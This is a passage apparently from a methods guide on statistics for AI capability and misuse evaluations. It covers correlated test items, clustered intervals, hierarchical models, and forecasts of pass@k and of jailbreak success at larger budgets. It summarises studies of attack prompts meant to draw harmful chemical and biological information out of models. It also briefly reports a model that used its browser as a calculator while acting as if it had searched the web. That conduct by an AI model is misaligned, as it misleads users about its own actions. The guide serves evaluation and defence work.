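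Agents show a similar range. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, and FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents. Values of r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. The lowest came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it averaged only 6.6%. Mustahsan and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor reliability, which makes sense for someone who relies on single runs. But a low r also means that repeat runs are worthwhile when estimating a low success rate. Khurdi's counts of damaging runs gave an r of 0.21.

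### Why pass@k keeps rising

The effective sample size applies to estimates of an average. It doesn't limit pass@k, because one success solves an item, however little the other attempts add to the average.

Putting the effective sample size into the pass@k formula gives badly wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, an effective sample size of two and an average success rate of 27% give a predicted 47% of problems solved, but the model solved 98% with 10,000 attempts.

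Differences in difficulty do slow pass@k down, as the beta-binomial example showed, because many of the attempts go to items that are too hard.

For two attempts, r gives the exact size of this effect. Both attempts fail with probability

(1 − p)² + r·p(1 − p)

where p is now the average success rate. The first term is the figure for identical items, so the second is the shortfall. If one item has a success rate of 50% and another is impossible for the model, p is 25% and r is one third. The shortfall is then 6.25 percentage points, and pass@2 is 37.5% instead of 44%. With more attempts, the shortfall depends on the whole difficulty distribution, and r alone isn't enough to calculate it.

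### Whether repeated runs are independent

As described earlier, Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between repeated runs of a small model on maths questions, with an r of 0.0007. Even dependence this weak could matter in a very long test. If the same value applied to attempts at one item within a single session, 3,000 attempts would count as about 970 independent ones. Spreading the attempts over several sessions is an easy precaution.

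In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts would, especially with agents. They fitted a statistical model to results on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Adding a parameter for extra variation made the statistical model fit markedly better.

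The findings may be compatible, since an agent's machines and tools can change between runs. The extra parameter may also reflect a model finding a particular task unusually easy for its overall ability. The simple statistical model can't represent that, so the mismatch could look like extra variation between runs. An evaluator can settle the question for a particular suite by repeating it on several days and comparing each item's success rates across days.

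### How often items share a cause

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results are correlated across prompts, partly because of similar wording and common failure points. Allowing for these correlations changed the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

The effect can be large when the groups are obvious. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups, using results from Anthropic's models. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives an effective sample size:

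| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

MGSM has ten translations of each question, so its ratio implies an r of about 0.28.

Safety tests also contain near-duplicate prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped attack prompts from the tool Garak by similarity of meaning. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

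In cybersecurity tests, faults in the test software can affect nearly every item. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight question-and-answer benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, the software cut off output at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 had given any answer. Fixing this and allowing enough tokens for the model to finish its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A separate fault tied to the token budget lowered one model's score by 81 points. Removing such a fault while raising the token cap would produce the kind of false jump described earlier, but across the whole suite.

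There is also evidence that most items are nearly independent. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measured the correlation left between pairs of items after allowing for each model's overall ability. This correlation averaged 0.011 or less on four large benchmarks, and at most about 2% of pairs exceeded 0.20. That is reassuring for large sets of general questions, but less so for a suite of agent tasks that share machines and a scaffold. The measurement also leaves out correlation due to overall ability, which the evaluator often doesn't know for a new model.

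### Zero successes on a suite of families

Suppose a suite has 60 items in 6 families of 10, and r within families is 0.3, close to the value for MGSM. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 60 items count as about 16 independent ones. If the model fails all 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its success rate of 3/16.2, or about 18%, instead of 3/60, or 5%.

This is only an approximation, because the effective sample size describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no successes. That chance depends on how success rates differ between families. If they follow a beta distribution with the same r, the bound is about 11%. If the model can't solve any items in some families and solves about 41% of items in the others, the bound is about 16%. A bound of 18% is therefore fairly cautious, and 5% is too low in both cases.

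The evaluator can't estimate r from a suite with no successes, because there is no variation to analyse. The estimate has to come from another source, such as partial scores, easier versions of the same items, or a stronger model's results. That estimate may not transfer well, so it helps to report the bound for several values of r. With r = 0.1 the rule of three gives about 9.5%, and with r = 0.6 it gives about 32%.

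### How a shared obstacle makes a jump

Two hypothetical test suites each have 50 items and an average success rate of 2%. Each test round attempts every item once. In the first suite, the items succeed independently. In the second, a single obstacle makes every item fail in 98% of rounds, and all 50 succeed in the remaining 2%.

| | Independent items | One shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2% | 2% |
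| Chance of any success in a round | 64% | 2% |
| Usual number solved when there is any success | 1 or 2 | 50 |

An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the chance of an early success that gives warning, and underestimate how far the score will jump. Under independence, ten rounds with no successes would have a probability of about 0.004%, so an evaluator who saw them would confidently conclude that the success rate is below 2%. With the shared obstacle, ten such rounds happen 82% of the time.

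An evaluator who wrongly assumes a shared obstacle makes the opposite errors. They expect a success in only 2% of rounds when one will appear in 64%, and they expect all the items in the suite to be solved when the first one is.

An obstacle that disappears only in some rounds has to come from something the items share within a round, such as a busy server or a safeguard that sometimes fails to load. The model's own random choices can't cause it, since each item gets a fresh attempt. Running more rounds will eventually reveal such an obstacle, with an 87% chance in 100 rounds. If many evaluators repeated the experiment, their average pass@k curve would be the same smooth curve as for independent items, but each evaluator would see the score stay at zero round after round and then jump to 100%.

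Other obstacles block every round until the budget is large enough. Suppose all 50 items require the model to unpack the same firmware image, which takes about 12 million tokens. With a cap of 8 million, a thousand rounds will produce no successes. A forecast based on those rounds will be too low for a cap of 16 million, whatever value of r the evaluator uses, because they contain no information about what happens after the image is unpacked. Raising the cap won't help if the obstacle is a missing tool or a consistent refusal.

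Repeat runs can distinguish these cases. If the jump came from a lucky round at an unchanged budget, the next round will have no successes 98% of the time. If it came from a larger cap, successes will recur at that cap and disappear at the old one.

### Finding shared failures in the records

1. Make a table with a row for each item and a column for each round, and mark the successes. Include the date, software version and stopping reason for each run. A column where everything fails suggests a fault in that round. A block of rows that fail in every round suggests a missing skill or tool, although the items may also just be hard.

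2. Compare joint results with what independence predicts. If one item fails in 80% of rounds and another in 70%, both should fail in 56%. When successes are rare, joint successes are more informative. Two items that each succeed in 5 of 100 rounds should succeed together in about one round out of 400. If they do so in 4 of the 100 rounds, the odds against coincidence are more than 100,000 to one. For a whole suite, the evaluator can look at the number of successes per round. In the suites above, its standard deviation is about 1 item if they are independent and 7 if they share the obstacle.

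3. Read the transcripts of failed runs and label the reason for each failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals, faulty tool use and failure patterns specific to certain models. In several agents, about 30% of messages included text saying that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. The UK AI Security Institute also found that two agents called tools in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to call one every turn. Habits like these can cause failures on many unrelated items.

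4. Sort the items into families by the causes found, and estimate r.

Joint results across rounds can't reveal an obstacle that is always present. If an item never succeeds, its results don't vary, so its failures are fully consistent with independence. To find such an obstacle, the evaluator has to change something, such as the tool, prompt, token cap or model, and see which items start to succeed together.

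The usual estimate of r for families of m items each is

r = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

B is m times the variance of the families' success rates, and W is the average variance of results within a family. Suppose a suite has six families of 10 items, and the model solves 6 items in one family and none in the others. The family success rates have a variance of 0.06, so B is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. The variance is 0.267 within the first family and zero within the others, so W is 0.267 / 6 = 0.044. This gives r = 0.56, and the 60 items count as about 10 independent items. The estimate is rough because there are only six families and it depends almost entirely on one of them.

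The groups also have to fit the question. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which measures how much scores differ between agent configurations, warns that pooling several tasks inflates r because it counts differences between tasks as differences between configurations. The paper also calculates r twice, once for all runs and once for runs that clear a first hurdle, which in a cyber test might be getting a working connection to the target. If r is high for all runs but low for those that connected, connection failures probably explain most of the agreement. The paper reports both figures because selecting runs by their outcome can bias the second.

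### Intervals that allow for families

The simplest remedy is to resample whole families, as the earlier example did with tasks, recalculate the score each time, and use the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates uncertainty, because it ignores differences between scenarios.

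A clustered standard error needs no resampling. Subtract the average score from each item's result, add up these differences within each family, square the family totals, add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of items. In the invented suite, the average is 0.1. The family with six successes has a total of 5 and each of the others has a total of −1, so the standard error is √(25 + 5)/60, or 9.1 percentage points. Treating the items as independent gives 3.9. These are the 95% intervals for the average score of 10%:

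| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Exact interval for 6 successes in 60 independent items | 4% to 21% |
| Clustered standard error | −8% to 28% |
| Resampling families | 0% to 30% |
| Exact interval for 1 success in 10 effective items | 0.3% to 45% |

The last three differ a lot because six families are too few for any of them to work well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are fewer groups. Few suites of dangerous-capability tasks have 50 families.

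Both clustered errors and resampling fail when there are no successes, because they give an interval of zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes a partial fix for resampling by adding an invented group that some resamples will include. The resulting interval depends on what the evaluator puts in that group.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods of computing intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. When questions were grouped, intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors missed the true value too often. Only intervals from a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, included the true value as often as intended at every size. The simulated data came from the same model, so the test favoured it.

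Hierarchical models extend this idea to several levels, such as attempts within items, items within families and families within domains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting them. In the version for one level of families, the number of successes in family j follows a binomial distribution with success rate pⱼ, and

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

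Here μ sets the typical success rate and σ sets how much families differ. The evaluator supplies prior distributions for both, and the software uses simulation to find which values fit the results.

The model estimates each family's success rate partly from its own results and partly from those of the other families, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the beta version, if families average 10% and r is 0.3, then α + β = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33 and α = 0.23. A family with 0 successes in 10 gets an estimate of 0.23/12.33, or 1.9%, instead of 0%. A family with 6 successes gets 6.23/12.33, or 51%, instead of 60%.

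Luettgau and colleagues show how this affects an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains' scores. The midway score is better if the domains matter equally, but two domains provide hardly any information about how Claude would score in a third.

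*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with resampling by group. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. A strong prior also keeps estimates stable, so stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. With few families and no successes, the prior for σ largely determines the upper bound, so the evaluator should report results under more than one prior.

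Software can also infer the families from the wording of the prompts, as Llewellyn and colleagues do. On one set of attack prompts, their method gave a success rate of 26% with an interval of 24% to 28%, while the same analysis with human-labelled groups gave 20%. The interval is narrow because it covers the groups in the test and not new ones. Two cyber tasks with very different descriptions can fail because of the same broken tool, so grouping by wording can't replace reading transcripts.

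### More families instead of more attempts

No method of analysis can make up for having too few families. With r = 0.3 within families, the options look like this:

| Suite | Effective items |
|---|---|
| 60 items in 6 families | 16 |
| 120 items in 6 families | 18 |
| 60 items in 12 families | 27 |
| 60 items in 30 families | 46 |

Doubling the items in the same six families adds less than two effective items, and even an unlimited number of items would count as only 20 effective items. Spreading the original 60 items over 12 families adds 11 effective items. New families take more work to build than variations on an existing task, but further variations add little once each family has several.

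The same reasoning applies to dividing runs between items and attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs, 4 attempts at each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 items. This assumes that differences between items account for five times as much variance as randomness between attempts (r = 0.83), which is higher than any value of r they measured. With r = 1/51, as in the rare-success example, the reduction is only about 23%.

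Testing more families gives a better estimate of how a model would do on a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't help to find a rare success on a particular one. At a success rate of 0.5%, 600 attempts at one item have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If the evaluator makes 10 attempts at each of 60 items, and the model can solve only one of them at that rate, the chance falls to about 5%. An evaluator who needs both could test many families with a few attempts each, then make several hundred attempts at the items where a success would matter most.

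## Forecasting success at budgets that were not tested

An attacker can often make more attempts than an evaluator can, so evaluators try to forecast success at large budgets from tests at small ones. If the small test produced some successes, forecasts can be fairly accurate for ten or more times as many attempts at the same items. The evidence for forecasts about longer attempts is much weaker. No method can predict a jump in success when the small-budget results show no sign of it.

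### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it, but the resulting forecasts can be far too high. The earlier beta-binomial suite with an average success rate (pass@1) of 1% has a pass@10 of 8.8%, so a line through those points multiplies success by 8.8 for every tenfold increase in attempts. The line gives 77% at 100 attempts and about 680% at 1,000, when the true values are 43% and 78%. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method often predicted success rates above 100% on real data too.

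They blame the points described earlier, which are dependent and vary in precision, but also the power law itself, which some suites don't follow and others follow only at large k.

For example, suppose the share of unsolved items after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates up to 10 attempts, and a straight line fitted to that range on log-log axes forecasts that 0.012% of items will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true share is 0.41%, 33 times as much, because the second term is by then the larger one. An evaluator would not notice the second term in the first 10 attempts because it is still too small.

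Taking logarithms twice prevents forecasts above 100%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits this formula to coding problems, where Q is pass@k and C is the compute used to train the model:

log(−log Q) = log A + a·log C + b·log k + d·log C·log k

For any one model this is a straight line in log k, and the last term makes the line steeper for models with more training compute. A line of this kind, applied to the same two points of the beta-binomial suite, forecasts 28% at 100 attempts and 51% at 1,000. Both forecasts are too low because the curve does not yet follow its power law by the tenth attempt.

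### Fitting the difficulty distribution

The alternative is to estimate how success rates vary between items and calculate pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a discretised beta fit. They set the distribution's maximum slightly above the highest observed rate, sorted the items' observed rates into bins, and chose the beta distribution that best matched the number of items in each bin. Binning helps with items that had no successes, because a beta density may be zero or infinite at a rate of exactly zero.

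Schaeffer and colleagues used the fit only to find the slope of the curve's tail. When Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecast pass@k, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. They attribute the error to the bins, which put too much weight on very hard items. The method also treats observed success rates as true ones. An item with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, which would put it in the lowest bin with impossible items.

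Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta-binomial model to the raw counts. The probability of s successes in n attempts at an item is

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood, and software searches for the α and β that make it largest. The forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of 200 items, and 165 items have no successes, 30 have one and 5 have two. The best beta-binomial fit is α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. An item then fails its first attempt with probability 4.5/5 and, if it does, fails its second with probability 5.5/6. The probability of failing both is 0.825, which matches the 165 items out of 200. The other two counts also match exactly. With these parameters, the forecast is 45% for pass@10 and 80% for pass@100.

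In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues spread the success rates of 64 items evenly between 0 and 100% and allowed 256 attempts in total. With the attempts divided equally, the typical forecast error at 1,000 attempts was 17 percentage points for the discretised fit and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. An even spread is a beta distribution, so the simulation compares the two fitting methods fairly, but it overstates how accurate both would be on success rates that don't follow a beta distribution.

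### Spending extra attempts on the hardest items

Forecasts at large k depend mostly on the items with the lowest success rates, so Kazdan and colleagues also direct more attempts to items with few successes. Each new attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. If three items have 0 successes in 5 attempts, 0 in 3, and 2 in 4, the second item gets the next attempt. The likelihood still works when items have different numbers of attempts, but the other two methods need equal numbers.

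If the evaluator somehow knew each item's success rate p, the best allocation for a simpler estimator would be proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

At k = 1,000, the formula assigns the most attempts to items with a success rate of 0.05%, about 3,000 times as many as to items at 1%. An item at 1% is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, so its exact rate hardly matters. The formula assigns no attempts to impossible items, but under the practical rule the evaluator keeps trying them, not knowing they are impossible.

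To test the whole method, Kazdan and colleagues used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from programming contests, the MATH benchmark, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its forecasts for 10 to 1,000 attempts with the true values. The beta-binomial forecasts with extra attempts on hard problems came closest across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so their typical error was about a third as large.

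It is unclear how much of this came from the choice of items, since Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate that effect on real data. In simulations, choosing items helped most when a suite had many easy items and a few very hard ones. When most items were hard, the rule spread attempts almost evenly. Many dangerous-capability suites probably have mostly hard items, so evaluators shouldn't expect the rule to help much there.

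### What a small test leaves open

A good fit to the counts doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per item reveal only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the items, where p is an item's success probability per attempt. Pass@k for k greater than n usually also depends on the averages of higher powers. Testing more items makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but doesn't reveal the higher ones.

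The 200-item example shows how much this can matter. Three very different suites would produce the same counts after two attempts per item:

| Attempts per item | 40% of items at p = 25%, the rest impossible | Fitted beta distribution | 98% of items at p = 8.3%, the rest always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 38% | 45% | 59% |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | nearly 100% |

The outer columns show the lowest and highest values that any difficulty distribution with these counts could give. Even a million items with two attempts each could not distinguish the three suites. Eight more attempts at each of the 200 items would separate the first two suites by about two standard errors.

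Singh and Singh then checked forecasts against Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts. They worked out what an evaluator with unlimited similar problems could learn from a few attempts at each. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Model and problems | Actual | Beta-binomial forecast from 64 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
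| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% | 0.09% to 17% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school maths | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.21% to 0.48% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 68% | 72% | 50% to 78% |

The ranges treat problems with no successes in 10,000 attempts as impossible, while the other columns give them a small success rate. The difference is noticeable only on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no successes.

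In three cases the forecast share of unsolved problems was between 6% and 43% too high, so the forecasts underestimated success, which is the more dangerous error if the capability is harmful. On grade-school maths the forecast share was about 210 times too low. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in at least 20% of attempts, and a smooth beta curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to a problem that hard. With 64 attempts, the top of each range is within about 4% of the bottom on both MATH sets, and the ranges on the other two sets narrow to almost a single value. The data then contain more information than the beta-binomial model uses.

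The main uncertainty comes from items with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, or 0.1% to 6% when forecasting 1,000 attempts from 16. The model may well fail all 16 attempts at such an item but will probably solve it within 1,000. Singh and Singh warn that the share of such items is only a rough guide to how wide the range will be.

None of these methods helps much when the test has no successes. The likelihood is then highest when every success rate is zero, so the beta-binomial forecast is 0% at any budget. Singh and Singh give an interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the difficulty distribution. If the exact interval for the share of items with no successes in n attempts runs from L to H, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between L^(k/n) and H. If a model fails all 10 attempts on each of 50 items, L is 92.9% and H is 100%, so pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 0%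 to 99.9%.

Forecasting which of two models will do better is harder still. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared a small maths model with four versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, on 3,000 problems. One version's single-attempt success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the original model's, but all four versions fell behind the original at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. Before drawing the longer samples, Yang fitted a flexible statistical model to 256 attempts per problem and recorded its forecasts. The forecasts were accurate near 256 attempts, but at larger budgets they depended on success rates too low to measure with 256 attempts.

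### Forecasting from more queries

A deployed model also receives new queries, and a few of them may be far more effective than any in the test. The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues forecasts how effective the best of n queries will be, given a smaller sample of m from the same source:

1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one output shows the behaviour of interest.
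2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test queries that score at least as high, from 1/m to 10/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, where a is negative.
5. For n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

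The line has some theoretical support. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of the share of values above a given score is then nearly linear in that score when the score is high. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for their scores, but they don't prove it.

The forecast can be worked out by hand using two points instead of ten. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth best has p = 10^−6 and the best has p = 10^−4. A tenfold drop in the share of queries, from 1% to 0.1%, has divided the exponent by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the best of 10,000 queries, and a further division gives about 1 in 60 for the best of 100,000. If the best test query had instead been at 10^−5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1 in 3,000. Fitting ten points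 makes the forecast less sensitive to a single query, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

They tested the method mainly on queries that another model wrote to obtain harmful chemical and biological information. For most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes much less compute than repeated sampling. The baseline was a log-normal method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

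| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail, mean log error | Log-normal, mean log error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most effective query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the most effective query, forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 in 86% of cases.

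A mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to being off by a factor of about 50. If it covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was below two percentage points. Larger tests also reduced the mean log error of forecasts at 10,000 queries, from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

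A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real misuse, because it used repeated sampling and counted any output that contained a key piece of information as a success. The mean log error was only 0.17 for forecasts of up to 10,000 queries. When no test query worked more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the queries always came from the same source, so they did not cover an attacker who adapts after each refusal. The method also needs at least ten queries with measurable probabilities, which a hard cyber suite may not provide.

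### Forecasts checked after release

In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data, although they had updated their software after the release.

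Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

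Williams and colleagues made their largest error on a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

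This method is still likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

### Forecasting from shorter runs

Forecasting across token budgets is harder because the first half of a run doesn't determine what can happen in the second half. The model may discover a password or get stuck, so the limits for fresh attempts don't apply here. The only general rule is that cumulative success can't fall as the budget grows.

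An evaluator can extend the recent trend to larger budgets, but equally reasonable methods give different forecasts. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed by 25 million tokens and 46 by 50 million. If every doubling adds six successes, 70 runs will have succeeded by 800 million tokens. If 10% of the remaining runs succeed with each doubling, the total will be about 65, and if the curve has just levelled off, it will stay at 46. The data are consistent with all three forecasts and with a jump to 90.

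The slope of a success curve at the largest budget tested is a weak guide to success at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving at the 30-million-token cap on SWE-Bench Pro, but judged from the shape of the curves that they would probably flatten soon after. The budget at which older models stop improving may also be a poor guide to where newer models will stop. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

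Runs that hit the token cap would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test of agents with caps of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. One model regularly hit the limit, but a much larger budget barely improved its success on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. The evaluators also used the finished runs to work out what success would have been at caps from 10,000 tokens upwards.

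Such estimates can mislead if models adjust how they work to fit their budget. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), 10 of 24 runs hit the token cap when agents received no notice about their budget, compared with 2 of 16 when they did. Four of the runs without the notice had already saved a correct solution when they hit the cap, but none of the runs with it had.

In the same paper, one model passed 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, because the agent had used up its budget before writing anything. The cap was too low for any useful forecast, since failures like these don't show how good the agent's solution would have been. For long tasks, partial scores are probably a better basis for a forecast.

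### Jumps that a smooth fit misses

A forecast's residuals, the actual results minus the forecasts, can help to show what went wrong. Each of these causes leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | What the smooth forecast does | Pattern in the residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Some items have p = 0 | Keeps rising towards 100% | Increasingly negative as attempts increase |
| A family of items shares an obstacle | Spreads the successes over many budgets | A whole family turns positive at once |
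| An item has a minimum token need | Stays near zero | Near zero at several caps, then one large positive value |
| The queries come from a new source | Continues the old trend | A shift at every budget, including small ones |

The first cause produces a plateau rather than a jump. A beta distribution gives no item a success probability of exactly zero, so the model treats impossible items as very hard ones that will eventually be solved. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a separate group of impossible items. This version helps with the plateau, but it can't predict that a new tool will make those items solvable.

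A new source of queries is the easiest cause to check, because the evaluator can repeat the small-budget test with the new queries. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they replaced recent OpenAI conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The other two causes usually become visible only after the jump, because the residuals are close to zero until then. A suite average can also hide a jump. If one item in a suite of 50 jumps from 0% to 100%, the average residual rises by only two percentage points, so evaluators should calculate residuals for each item and each family.

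### Why forecast intervals are too narrow

Most fits treat the items as independent, so their intervals are too narrow if items share causes of failure.

Suppose an evaluator uses 50 items to forecast a pass@1,000 of 30% for a set of tasks. If the items are independent, the standard error is 6.5 points and the 95% interval is about 17% to 43%. If they fall into five families of 10 with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, they count as about 13.5 independent items, so the standard error rises to 12.5 points and the interval widens to about 6% to 54%. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the shape of the difficulty distribution.

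The correlation also makes a missed forecast less surprising. If the forecast is 5 successes among the 50 items and 15 succeed, the result is 4.7 standard deviations above the forecast for independent items, but only 2.4 with these families. A gap of 2.4 is still unusual, but it could come from one family doing well. Resampling whole families gives more realistic intervals here too, as long as the evaluator refits the model each time.

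### Testing a forecast on hidden data

A back-test shows how well a method would have predicted results that the evaluator already has:

1. Hide the largest budgets. With 1,000 attempts per item, fit the model to the first 10 and hide the rest. For token budgets, use separate runs at the smaller caps where possible.
2. Choose the method and record its forecasts and intervals before looking at the hidden results. Trying several methods and keeping the best makes the errors look too small.
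3. Compare the forecast with simple alternatives, such as no change from the last tested budget. OpenAI's study shows that such a baseline can be hard to beat.
4. Report errors both in percentage points and as ratios. On grade-school maths, the beta-binomial forecast was wrong by only 0.2 points, but by a factor of 210 in the share of unsolved problems.
5. Repeat the test from several starting points, such as 10 to 100 attempts and 100 to 1,000, and with whole families of items left out. Record whether the errors are mostly in one direction and how quickly they grow.
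6. Extrapolate no further than the back-test did. If the method did well from 10 attempts to 1,000, a forecast from 1,000 to 100,000 covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

The last rule sets an upper limit but doesn't guarantee that forecasts within it will be accurate. A forecast for 100,000 attempts depends on items with success rates around 1 in 100,000, and a back-test that ends at 1,000 attempts contains almost no information about them. Forecasting to ten times the tested number of attempts is a safer default. For token budgets, the evidence seems to support forecasting at most one or two doublings ahead, so an evaluator who needs to know about a budget ten times larger should make at least a few runs at that budget.
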